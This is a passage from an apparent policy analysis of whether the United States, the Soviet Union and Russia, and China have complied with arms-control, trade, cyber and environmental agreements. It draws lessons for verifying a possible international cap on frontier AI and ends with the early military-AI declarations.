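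The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is a clear case of a rival signing a treaty in bad faith and hiding the breach for years. It is a weaker example of a treaty constraining the United States. President Richard Nixon had unilaterally ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and the armed forces destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The country was therefore in compliance before it ratified the convention in 1975, as NTI's *United States Biological Overview* notes. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, the United States would still have had no biological weapons, and the Soviet Union would probably still have built them.

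The Biological Weapons Convention turned the American policy of renouncing biological weapons into a legal duty, which later presidents could not quietly drop. It may also have made Western governments slower to suspect Soviet cheating. But the Soviet Union gained little usable power from its breach, because the United States could answer any biological attack with nuclear weapons. A secret lead in frontier AI could be worth much more.

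### Russia's breach of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while each other's inspectors watched. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846, more than twice as many as the United States. Inspections ended in 2001 under the treaty's terms.

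American officials say that Russia began developing the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, in the mid-2000s. In 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty let a country test a missile to a banned range from a fixed launcher if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

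American intelligence detected Russia's breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty without inspectors. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied the breach and made its own accusations, mainly that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. By the end of 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the 9M729 missile. NATO backed the American finding that December, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

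Publications from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published Dodge and Hochberg's article, argue that Washington tends to keep following an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, in order to protect the process. The five years between the public accusation and the withdrawal are good evidence for this. The United States flight-tested a missile of the banned type 16 days after withdrawing, but did not send a new land-based launcher for such missiles abroad until 2024, when it sent one to the Philippines for an exercise. Most of the decade before then passed after American intelligence had detected the breach.

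It is less clear how much the delay hurt the United States. Throughout those years it had similar missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed, and it could lawfully research land-based ones. Many American officials also thought the treaty was still useful because it gave them a legal basis for rallying European allies against Russia.

Costlow suggests that limits on long-range weapons may have pushed Russia towards intermediate-range ones. Russian leaders had complained for years that China and other neighbours could have such missiles while Russia could not. Japan had also concluded by 1934 that its limit no longer suited it, but it gave notice and left its treaty rather than staying in and cheating as Russia did.

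### Agreements with inspectors

Moscow did, however, make the cuts required by two treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, and both had made the required cuts by the end of 2001. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both countries met those limits by the deadline in February 2018.

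Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year, and they made 328 in all. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the hosts took off its nose section to show how many warheads it carried. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them but not study their design. Each country also monitored the other's weapons by satellite, and the two exchanged thousands of notifications about weapons movements. The two governments argued about details but did not accuse each other of hiding a large force.

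Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia openly refused to resume them in 2022, so the United States knew at once. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, but said it would still respect the limits. American officials found it in breach of the inspection rules but did not think it had gone far above the limits on weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026.

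The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, involves far more countries. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed all of it, with international inspectors at the destruction plants. This is probably the largest verified disarmament in history. Russia had the largest stock, about 40,000 tonnes built at great expense, and finished destroying it in 2017.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could confirm only the destruction of weapons that governments had declared. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that Russia had developed and never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state. Syria joined the convention in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and later attacked its own people with sarin and chlorine. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspect site in another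 member country, but none has used that power.

The Chemical Weapons Convention worked well against large arsenals but poorly against small hidden stocks. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage a small stock can do. A few kilograms of nerve agent can kill many people but cannot change the balance of power between major states.

### How the United States has behaved

Dodge and Hochberg are broadly right that the United States did not cheat on major arms treaties, since there is no known American counterpart to Biopreparat or the 9M729. But the United States has been late in meeting its obligations, and it has withdrawn from several treaties.

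The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons in July 2023, 11 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. Environmental rules and local opposition to incinerators caused much of the delay, which American officials reported openly. Congress had also weakened the convention at home. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. If Russia or China had passed such a law, American sceptics would probably cite it as proof of bad faith.

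In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited defences against long-range missiles since 1972. The treaty would have blocked the defences he wanted against countries such as North Korea and Iran. He did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia responded by renouncing START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

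The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the borders. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983. Moscow denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and agreed to take the radar down. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout and won this concession partly by holding up further arms agreements until Moscow gave way.

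In November 2020 the United States also left the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Washington had complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia. Russia left the treaty a year later. In 2018 the United States had pulled out of the nuclear agreement with Iran, a political commitment rather than a treaty, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its terms.

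In each case the United States left openly, and when it left a treaty it followed the agreed procedure. These departures show that the United States can leave an arms treaty once a president decides that it no longer serves American interests. They also give other governments a reason to doubt American promises. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably fear that Beijing would limit its AI companies for several years and a new American president would then withdraw with six months' notice.

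### Does a high rate of compliance mean much?

Legal scholars and political scientists have long disagreed about what such records show. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that most states keep most of their agreements because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, save effort by not reconsidering every rule each time it applies, and feel some obligation to keep their word. The Chayeses think failures to comply usually result from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time needed to make a change, so they mostly recommend discussion and practical help instead of punishment.

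The late destruction of American chemical weapons fits this account well. The United States wanted to comply, ran into legal and technical problems, accepted extra reporting and finished destroying the weapons. The Soviet biological weapons programme does not fit, because the treaty's wording was clear enough and Moscow was able to comply.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high because most treaties require little. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. States gain little by breaking a shallow treaty, so it needs no enforcement. As treaties become deeper, the reward for cheating grows, and so does the punishment needed to deter it. A good record under shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave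 under a demanding one.

The ban on biological weapons required nothing new of the United States, which had already given them up, but a great deal of the Soviet Union, which had just decided to build more. American compliance and Soviet cheating may partly reflect the two countries' political systems, but the two governments also had very different incentives to cheat.

Downs and his colleagues hold that deep agreements can succeed, but only with enforcement to match. The INF Treaty was deep by most standards, and it had the most intrusive inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union had yet accepted. A sceptic could answer that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending anyway, which would make the treaty shallower than it looks. Nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty, so the dispute is hard to settle. A cap on frontier AI would be deep for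 both the United States and China, so general figures on compliance give little reason to expect that they would comply with it.

### Why governments refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman argue that governments rarely avoid arms races by admitting inspectors because an inspector who can see whether a state is cheating can often see its other secrets as well. A workable agreement must reveal enough to reassure one side without making the other easier to attack.

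They set this out in a model in which one state might arm in secret and another watches it. In each period a secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and the watching state detects an unfinished effort with probability τ. Arming costs k. A successful cheat gains W compared with being caught and punished. The agreement saves the two states S by sparing them an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use that saving to reward compliance. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the other state has no reason to cheat when

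[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k

The left side is the reward a cheating state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because inspectors find it or because the new weapon appears. The right side is what the state expects to gain from trying. Suppose W is 60, S is 10 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching state must detect it about 44% of the time. If the chance of success is 15%, it must detect the effort about 76% of the time. A modest increase in how quickly a state is likely to succeed at cheating therefore requires much better monitoring.

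Better monitoring may also expose the inspected state's weaknesses. With enough access, the monitoring state would gain more from attacking, or from building weapons that target those weaknesses, than from keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely give, no agreement is possible.

In the model, two states that could inspect each other without this side effect would always be able to agree, however little they trusted each other and however tempting it was to cheat. This directly challenges Colin Gray's view that enemies cannot agree because they are enemies. It also weakens the inference that a government that blocks inspectors must be hiding a violation.

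Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. After 1991 it had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and by 1996 it had suspended its programmes. It still obstructed inspectors, mainly at presidential palaces and at the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. He had reason to fear the inspectors, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

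The interwar powers limited battleships because each took years to build, and spies could watch the shipyards. They could not agree on aircraft, since a factory for airliners could soon turn out bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, but Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could instead have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easy to check but very disruptive to ordinary life. The ban on AI research that Scher and colleagues propose has a similar logic.

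The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can check for cheating without opening every sensitive site to inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at one missile factory in each country. Inspectors at the Soviet plant could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew this would miss some violations but judged it sufficient.

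The theory is better at explaining why states sign agreements than why they cheat. In the model, states make only agreements that neither side would want to break. Yet governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention with almost no monitoring, and the Soviet Union broke it at once. Perhaps the United States underestimated how much the Soviet Union wanted the weapons because it thought them nearly useless.

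Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), examines when rivals become willing to negotiate. According to the New Books Network, it finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreement possible by creating uncertainty. Gorbachev's rise to power is an obvious example. If the book is right, the United States may gain more from having a workable proposal ready when China's leadership changes than from waiting for a more trustworthy government in Beijing.

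### What separated the agreements that held

| Agreement | Could others see a large breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Yes, by ordinary spying | Battleship limits held until Japan left with notice |
| Biological ban | No | The Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| ABM Treaty | Yes, by satellite | Moscow removed an illegal radar; the United States later left |
| INF Treaty | Yes with inspectors, later only by intelligence | Held at first; Russia cheated after inspections ended |
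| START and New START | Yes, by satellite and inspection | Both sides largely kept the limits |
| Chemical ban | Yes for declared stocks, rarely for hidden ones | Members destroyed declared stocks; Russia and Syria kept or made others |

The clearest difference between the agreements that were kept and those that were violated is whether other parties could detect a breach large enough to matter. The Soviet Union and Russia account for most of the serious violations here, but they also kept several agreements for years at a time. The Soviet government destroyed its intermediate-range missiles in front of American inspectors while Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program, was still operating. The difference in monitoring can largely explain this mixed record, which contradicts the theory that authoritarian states always cheat.

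Detecting a breach was not enough without an effective response. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army after the First World War, and Allied inspectors supervised the army closely for several years. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other powers knew about Germany's later violations but did nothing effective about them. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, the United States was willing to withhold something Moscow wanted. Agreements held best when the other side could respond before a violation changed the balance of power, and when the cheater expected that response.

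The value of the forbidden weapon also mattered. Adding a few warheads above the New START limit would have gained Russia almost nothing, because each side already had enough to destroy the other. Coe and Vaynman argue more generally that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none.

Finally, agreements lasted only while each government preferred them to the alternative. Japan in 1934, the United States in 2001 and Russia in the 2000s all decided that a limit no longer suited them. Inspections can reveal such a change early, and a long notice period can give others time to respond, but neither can prevent it.

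These are only a few cases, and governments chose what to limit partly based on what they could check, so the pattern doesn't guarantee that adding inspectors to a future treaty would make countries comply with it. It does suggest that the sceptics' premise about cheating is strongest for agreements whose breaches are easy to hide and bring a quick advantage, and weakest for those that limit large, slow-moving things that a rival can count.

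## Whether China has kept agreements in trade, cyber and other fields

China was not a party to most of the arms treaties that Moscow kept or broke, so the evidence about China comes mainly from trade, hacking and the environment. Dodge and Hochberg claim that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses state power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. Their one concrete example is an article on the decline of American telecom equipment makers such as Lucent. One industry's history cannot establish a consistent pattern, though two decades of trade disputes come closer to doing so.

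### How China responds when it loses a trade case

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a complaint, and a panel of experts decides it. If the losing country doesn't change its policy, the winner may retaliate, usually with tariffs.

The law professor Zhou writes in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* that by October 2021 other World Trade Organization (WTO) members had brought 47 complaints against China about 34 separate matters. China had settled 15 of the 27 completed matters and carried out rulings in the other 12. Zhou counts one major failure, over films. China had reserved imports of books, recordings and films for state companies. It opened most of this trade but kept control of film imports, and instead offered the United States more access for its films.

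The rare earths case was a harder test. China had restricted exports of these metals, partly to conserve them, and the WTO's judges held that China's terms of entry barred it from using conservation as a defence. Zhou considers the ruling unreasonably rigid, but China still removed the restrictions. Outside anti-dumping cases (disputes over duties on unfairly cheap imports), Zhou rates China's record as better than those of the other main users of the system. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, gives a more modest summary of his earlier book, that China's record is no worse than that of other trading nations.

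However, China often complied late and did no more than the ruling required. A country that loses a WTO case owes nothing for the harm it did before the ruling, so it can benefit from delay. Apart from anti-dumping cases, every case that China fought to a ruling took at least three years from complaint to compliance. During the dispute over charges on foreign car parts, which lasted about three and a half years, China's protected car industry grew into the second largest in the world. China imposed duties on American chicken in 2010 and ended them only in 2018, after losing a case about them. In 2016, a year after China lifted its restrictions on rare earths, the United States and the European Union challenged similar restrictions on other raw materials.

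Other WTO members do this too. The United States kept using zeroing, a method of calculating anti-dumping duties, despite repeated rulings against it. The United States and the EU have also faced more compliance proceedings and retaliation requests than any other members. This is a fair answer to the charge that China is unusually dishonest, but it would be little comfort under an AI agreement, where a three-year breach might matter more than any later correction.

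Many of the rulings also suited Beijing. Ending discriminatory tax rebates for chipmakers and subsidies for wind turbines fitted reforms that the government already wanted and did little harm to those industries. Zhou concludes that China uses adverse rulings to push through domestic reform while limiting their effect on its main goals. Zhou and Zhang (2017), in *Anti-dumping Practices and China's Implementation of WTO Rulings*, trace China's anti-dumping duties mainly to protection, retaliation and industrial policy. China's compliance has been slowest and hardest to check in anti-dumping cases.

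### Breaking the rules and exploiting their gaps

*Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?* (2019) responds to vague allegations that China cheats by distinguishing whether it obeys the rulings against it from whether it follows WTO rules overall. A country can obey every ruling and still break rules that nobody has challenged. American officials mostly address overall compliance, which the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the government's trade agency, assesses every year. Its latest assessment, the *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), lists concerns ranging from industrial subsidies and pressure to transfer technology to online piracy and bad-faith trademarks. The previous edition called China's compliance poor, according to *USTR Report Criticizes WTO Compliance by China* (Finn, 2025).

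But according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, an earlier edition attributed the "vast majority of the harm" to China's state-led economy and only a small part to what it called periodic non-compliance. Much of what Americans call cheating is therefore behaviour that the agreement did not prohibit. China did promise that its state-owned companies would buy and sell on purely commercial grounds and that markets would set prices, but Zhou points out that no member had brought a case under these clauses.

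Secrecy makes some breaches almost impossible to prove. China's reports on its subsidies leave out much of what state-owned companies do. In 2020 the government reportedly told state importers to stop buying Australian coal but published no order, so Australia had no formal measure to challenge. This is the closest match in trade to the conduct Dodge and Hochberg describe, because the instruction apparently came from the central government and bypassed the enforcement system.

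Beijing replies that it has kept its promises and that Washington has not. Since 2023 its commerce ministry has published an annual report on American compliance, in which it accuses the United States of "trade bullying" and double standards (MOFCOM 2025). A Chinese business chamber has argued that American officials should not count WTO cases as evidence against China (Inside Trade, *Chinese business rep*). That argument holds for unproven complaints but not for cases China lost.

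The enforcement system behind China's better results has since broken down. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped functioning in December 2019. It cannot hear cases, so a losing country can now avoid a ruling by appealing. The United States and the EU did this first, and China followed in a dispute over solar panels. Zhou expects China to comply less if this continues.

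### The promise to buy American goods

In January 2020 the first Trump administration and China signed the Phase One agreement to calm their trade war. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. This promise is easier to check than most international promises because both countries publish trade figures.

China bought none of the extra $200 billion of US exports it had promised to buy in its trade deal with the Trump administration. The economist Chad Bown calculated in *China Bought None of the Extra $200 Billion of US Exports in Trump's Trade Deal* (2022) that China's purchases came to about 58% of the promised total, not enough to match its 2017 purchases. It came closest in farm products, at 83% of the target, and did much worse in energy, at 37%.

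China's commerce ministry blamed the shortfall on the pandemic, the global recession and disrupted supply chains, which explain some of it. Tourists and students could not travel. Airlines also took few Boeing aircraft after regulators grounded the 737 MAX. The targets were far above any previous level of trade, and private companies made many of the purchasing decisions. But China's total imports of goods rose by about 30% in 2021, so it was able to buy more from abroad, and it bought most of the increase from other countries. The shortfall is strong evidence that Beijing did not prioritize the promise, and weaker evidence that it never meant to try.

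China did better on reforming its own rules, but in February 2022 the Trade Representative concluded that the agreement's reforms in intellectual property and financial services reflected changes China had already been planning, according to Voice of Muscatine's *USTR critical of China in new report to Congress* (2022). China had also failed to carry out significant commitments on approving genetically modified crops. In April 2025 USTR (2025) found that China had still not implemented, or had only partly implemented, several of its promises on intellectual property. Scholars who distrust high rates of compliance would expect China to comply best where the agreement required least, as it did here.

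The agreement allowed the United States to impose new tariffs in response to the shortfall, but the Biden administration kept the existing ones and added none over the missed purchases. China therefore faced little penalty for a breach that anyone could see in the monthly trade figures.

### The pledge to stop stealing trade secrets

In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The pledge was a political commitment and did not cover ordinary espionage. Stealing jet engine designs, for example, could help both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer, but it would break the promise only if it was meant to help the manufacturer.

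In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye identified 262 networks compromised since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It found that active intrusions had fallen by about 90% in two years.

The pledge can explain only part of that fall, which began in mid-2014, before the 2015 summit. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and shortly before the summit US officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and had his own reasons to stop officers hacking for private profit. Part of the apparent restraint may have been better concealment, since FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected and some of the work was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful.

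It did not last. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working for China's Ministry of State Security in a campaign that broke into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. Beijing accused Washington of inventing the case and said it had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets.

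If the charges are right, a central state agency committed the breach, so it can't be blamed on weak local enforcement. The case supports sceptics who doubt the value of an unverified Chinese pledge. It also suggests that credible threats can change Beijing's behaviour, at least for a while, since the clearest fall in hacking came when the United States was naming hackers and preparing penalties.

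### The banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty with nearly universal membership, required all countries to end production by 2010, and China reported that it had done so.

Scientists discovered the breach by measuring CFC-11 in the atmosphere. The gas stays there for about half a century, so once production ended its concentration should have fallen at a predictable rate. Stephen Montzka and colleagues found in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The best explanation was a rise in emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Differences between measuring stations suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation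 Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers and gathered evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

In *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues attributed much of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. They used measurements from stations on islands in South Korea and Japan, where CFC-11 levels rose sharply when the wind blew from polluted areas. By tracing the winds backwards with computer models, they estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 each year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. Most of eastern China's increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

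Chinese officials at first said their inspectors had found too little illegal production to explain such a rise, but they also raided factories, prosecuted offenders and promised better monitoring. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, no higher than before the increase, as Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in *A Decline in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China* (2021). Global emissions fell by roughly a quarter.

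Nobody has shown that Beijing ordered or approved the production. The central government had little to gain from it and wanted to avoid embarrassment under a treaty it generally supported. Still, the breach went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. The monitoring worked without China's consent because the gas drifted to instruments in other countries.

### Arms control and proliferation

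Arms control is closer to military AI than trade or foam is, but outsiders have been able to establish much less about China's compliance. The latest public findings are in the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024. The department uses "violation" only when it has reached a firm conclusion, and "concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. It finds Russia in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and reports concerns about China over research by military medical institutions on toxins with possible uses in weapons.

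The U.S. State Department assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean that China violated the Biological Weapons Convention for several years after joining it in 1984. China has submitted the convention's voluntary annual declarations since 1989 but has never disclosed the programme, and the department cannot tell whether China destroyed all of it. China says that it has always complied and blames the United States for the lack of inspections. The United States did reject a draft inspection protocol in 2001, so that complaint has some merit.

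The unclassified text of the 2025 edition identified no new problems with nuclear testing, though it included complaints about secrecy. In February 2026 a senior American official accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. Both countries have signed the 1996 treaty banning such tests, but neither has ratified it and it is not in force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the accusation was the first direct American charge that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. Beijing called the charge groundless and a pretext for American nuclear tests. Donald Trump had said in October 2025 that American tests would resume.

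Independent monitors could not determine whether the charge was true. The treaty's monitoring network, which is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT, recorded two far weaker tremors 12 seconds apart. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. A country can also muffle a test by conducting it in a large underground cavity. In hard rock, this can make the explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test might register as one of 10 to 20 tons.

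Seismic sensors closer to China's Lop Nur test site would help resolve the accusation that it tested a nuclear weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that, according to American officials, China refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States permits near its own site in Nevada. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that the State Department had already complained in 2020 that China was blocking the monitoring organisation's access to sensors. By refusing, China chose to leave the accusation impossible to resolve, though the refusals don't prove that it tested a weapon, since inspectors can reveal secrets unrelated to a breach.

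China's record on nuclear and missile exports is mixed. According to The Washington Times (2026), a Congressional Research Service report of May 2026 found that the Chinese government had stopped directly taking part in nuclear proliferation and in transfers of complete missile systems. But Chinese companies and other entities continued to supply sensitive goods, and American officials have repeatedly complained that China's export controls are weak. Beijing says it enforces them strictly.

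### Unwilling or unable

Deliberate cheating and weak enforcement may cause the same harm, but they need different remedies. Threats and penalties can change the mind of a government that is cheating, while inspectors, equipment and better data are more useful to one that has lost control of its factories or provinces.

China has had serious trouble of the second kind. Promotion for local officials has long depended heavily on economic growth, which gives them a reason to protect polluters that provide jobs and taxes. During the national campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement. Conditions improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. Hebei and Shandong were also the two provinces that Rigby and colleagues identified as the main source of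 CFC-11.

Michael Greenstone and colleagues measured the deception in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Reported levels of coarse particles jumped by about 35% when Beijing replaced locally controlled air monitors with automatic ones that sent their readings directly to the central government. The jump reflected past underreporting by local officials rather than dirtier air, and the automatic monitors largely stopped them from misleading the central government.

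Civil nuclear power shows that Chinese regulation can work. The regulators answer to the Communist Party, like other Chinese officials, but they have technical expertise, central backing and contact with international inspectors. An AI agreement that depended on a politically independent Chinese regulator would probably fail, but an agreement could instead require competent central inspectors and readings that foreigners could check, which China has managed before.

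China can also use weak enforcement as an excuse. It watches its citizens closely, so it could probably do more to stop companies from selling missile parts, and it may tolerate sales that serve its foreign policy. One way to tell whether the state allowed a violation is to look at how it responds when others produce evidence. On CFC-11, China disputed the numbers but closed factories, and emissions fell, which fits a failure of control. Its response on commercial hacking fits a decision by the state, because it denied the accusations and the hacking continued.

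### From trade and foam to military technology

China has complied best when a breach was visible, continuing it would bring a real penalty or embarrassment, and obeying did not threaten an important goal. The Phase One purchases showed that visibility alone was not enough. Dodge and Hochberg describe a country that consistently avoids its duties, which fits the hacking pledge well but not the WTO rulings or CFC-11.

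China's conduct in the South China Sea is a reason not to read too much into the trade cases. In July 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified, ruled that its claim to historic rights over most of those waters had no legal basis. China had refused to take part. It declared the ruling void and has kept patrolling the disputed waters and using the bases it built there. The breach was public, but no court could make China give up something its leaders considered vital. They could treat a cap on frontier AI the same way if they came to see AI as the key to military power.

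Cheating is also easier to tolerate in a trade agreement than in an arms agreement. A country that loses sales to a hidden subsidy can retaliate later and recover some of the loss. Retaliation may come too late against a rival that has used a secret advance to gain a lasting military lead.

An AI agreement would be easier to enforce than a trade agreement in one respect, because far fewer organisations are involved. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, contrasts the 50,000 exporters that American trade policy tried to influence with perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier of AI in both countries. Beijing could summon the heads of its leading developers far more easily than it could inspect every foam factory, so it would be less able to blame a large breach on local officials. Local loyalties could still weaken enforcement, since provinces compete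 for data centres and favour local companies such as iFlytek in Anhui.

The method that exposed CFC-11 would not work for AI, because training a model releases no distinctive gas for a foreign station to detect. Checking a cap on compute would probably require the kind of access that China has refused near Lop Nur. China may be changing its position on such access. According to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026), the Trump administration was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites in October 2026, and the two governments were discussing them. If the visits take place, how much China lets the Americans see will be better evidence of its attitude to inspections of military technology than any trade case.

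## How China, Russia and the United States have treated AI commitments so far

No state has yet accepted a serious limit on AI, so none has had the chance to cheat on one. Governments have signed or refused to sign declarations, joined or obstructed talks, and made a few promises so loosely worded that a breach would be hard to identify.

Critics of China often conflate breaking an agreement, refusing to join one, and getting around American rules. Chinese companies that smuggle chips, for example, may break American law, but Beijing never agreed to those rules. Broken agreements are the best evidence of how a state would behave after signing one, and there are hardly any cases involving AI.

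### Who endorsed the declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States launched its own Political Declaration on the subject the same month. The declaration and the summit texts are all political commitments.

| Text | Endorsers | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
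| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague (2023) | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | 54 by March 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul (2024) | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña (2026) | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

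The February 2026 declaration from the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it at the summit. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. Russia and Israel also refused to endorse it, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

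The text required little of them. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. Several people at the summit also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies.

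McBride and Thierer cite China's refusal of the 2024 blueprint as evidence that AI agreements will never bind illiberal states. Seventeen months later, the United States refused the next text in the same series. Neither refusal is strong evidence that a country cannot be trusted with a treaty, since a government can decline a declaration because of who wrote it, how it is worded or short-term politics.

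DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that China and Russia stayed out of the Political Declaration because the United States had written it. China's endorsement of the Dutch and South Korean text that year supports this. But China then refused to endorse those two countries' second text, so US authorship can't be the whole explanation.

The 2024 blueprint included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported. American officials were then urging every country to make that promise. In 2025, however, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear forces. The 2026 REAIM text left out a proposal for a binding agreement on the same subject. All three powers seem willing to say that humans should decide on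 nuclear use, but not to let other countries write the rule.

### Russia and the United States at the Geneva conference

Most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto. Russia and the United States argue that the existing laws of war are enough, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

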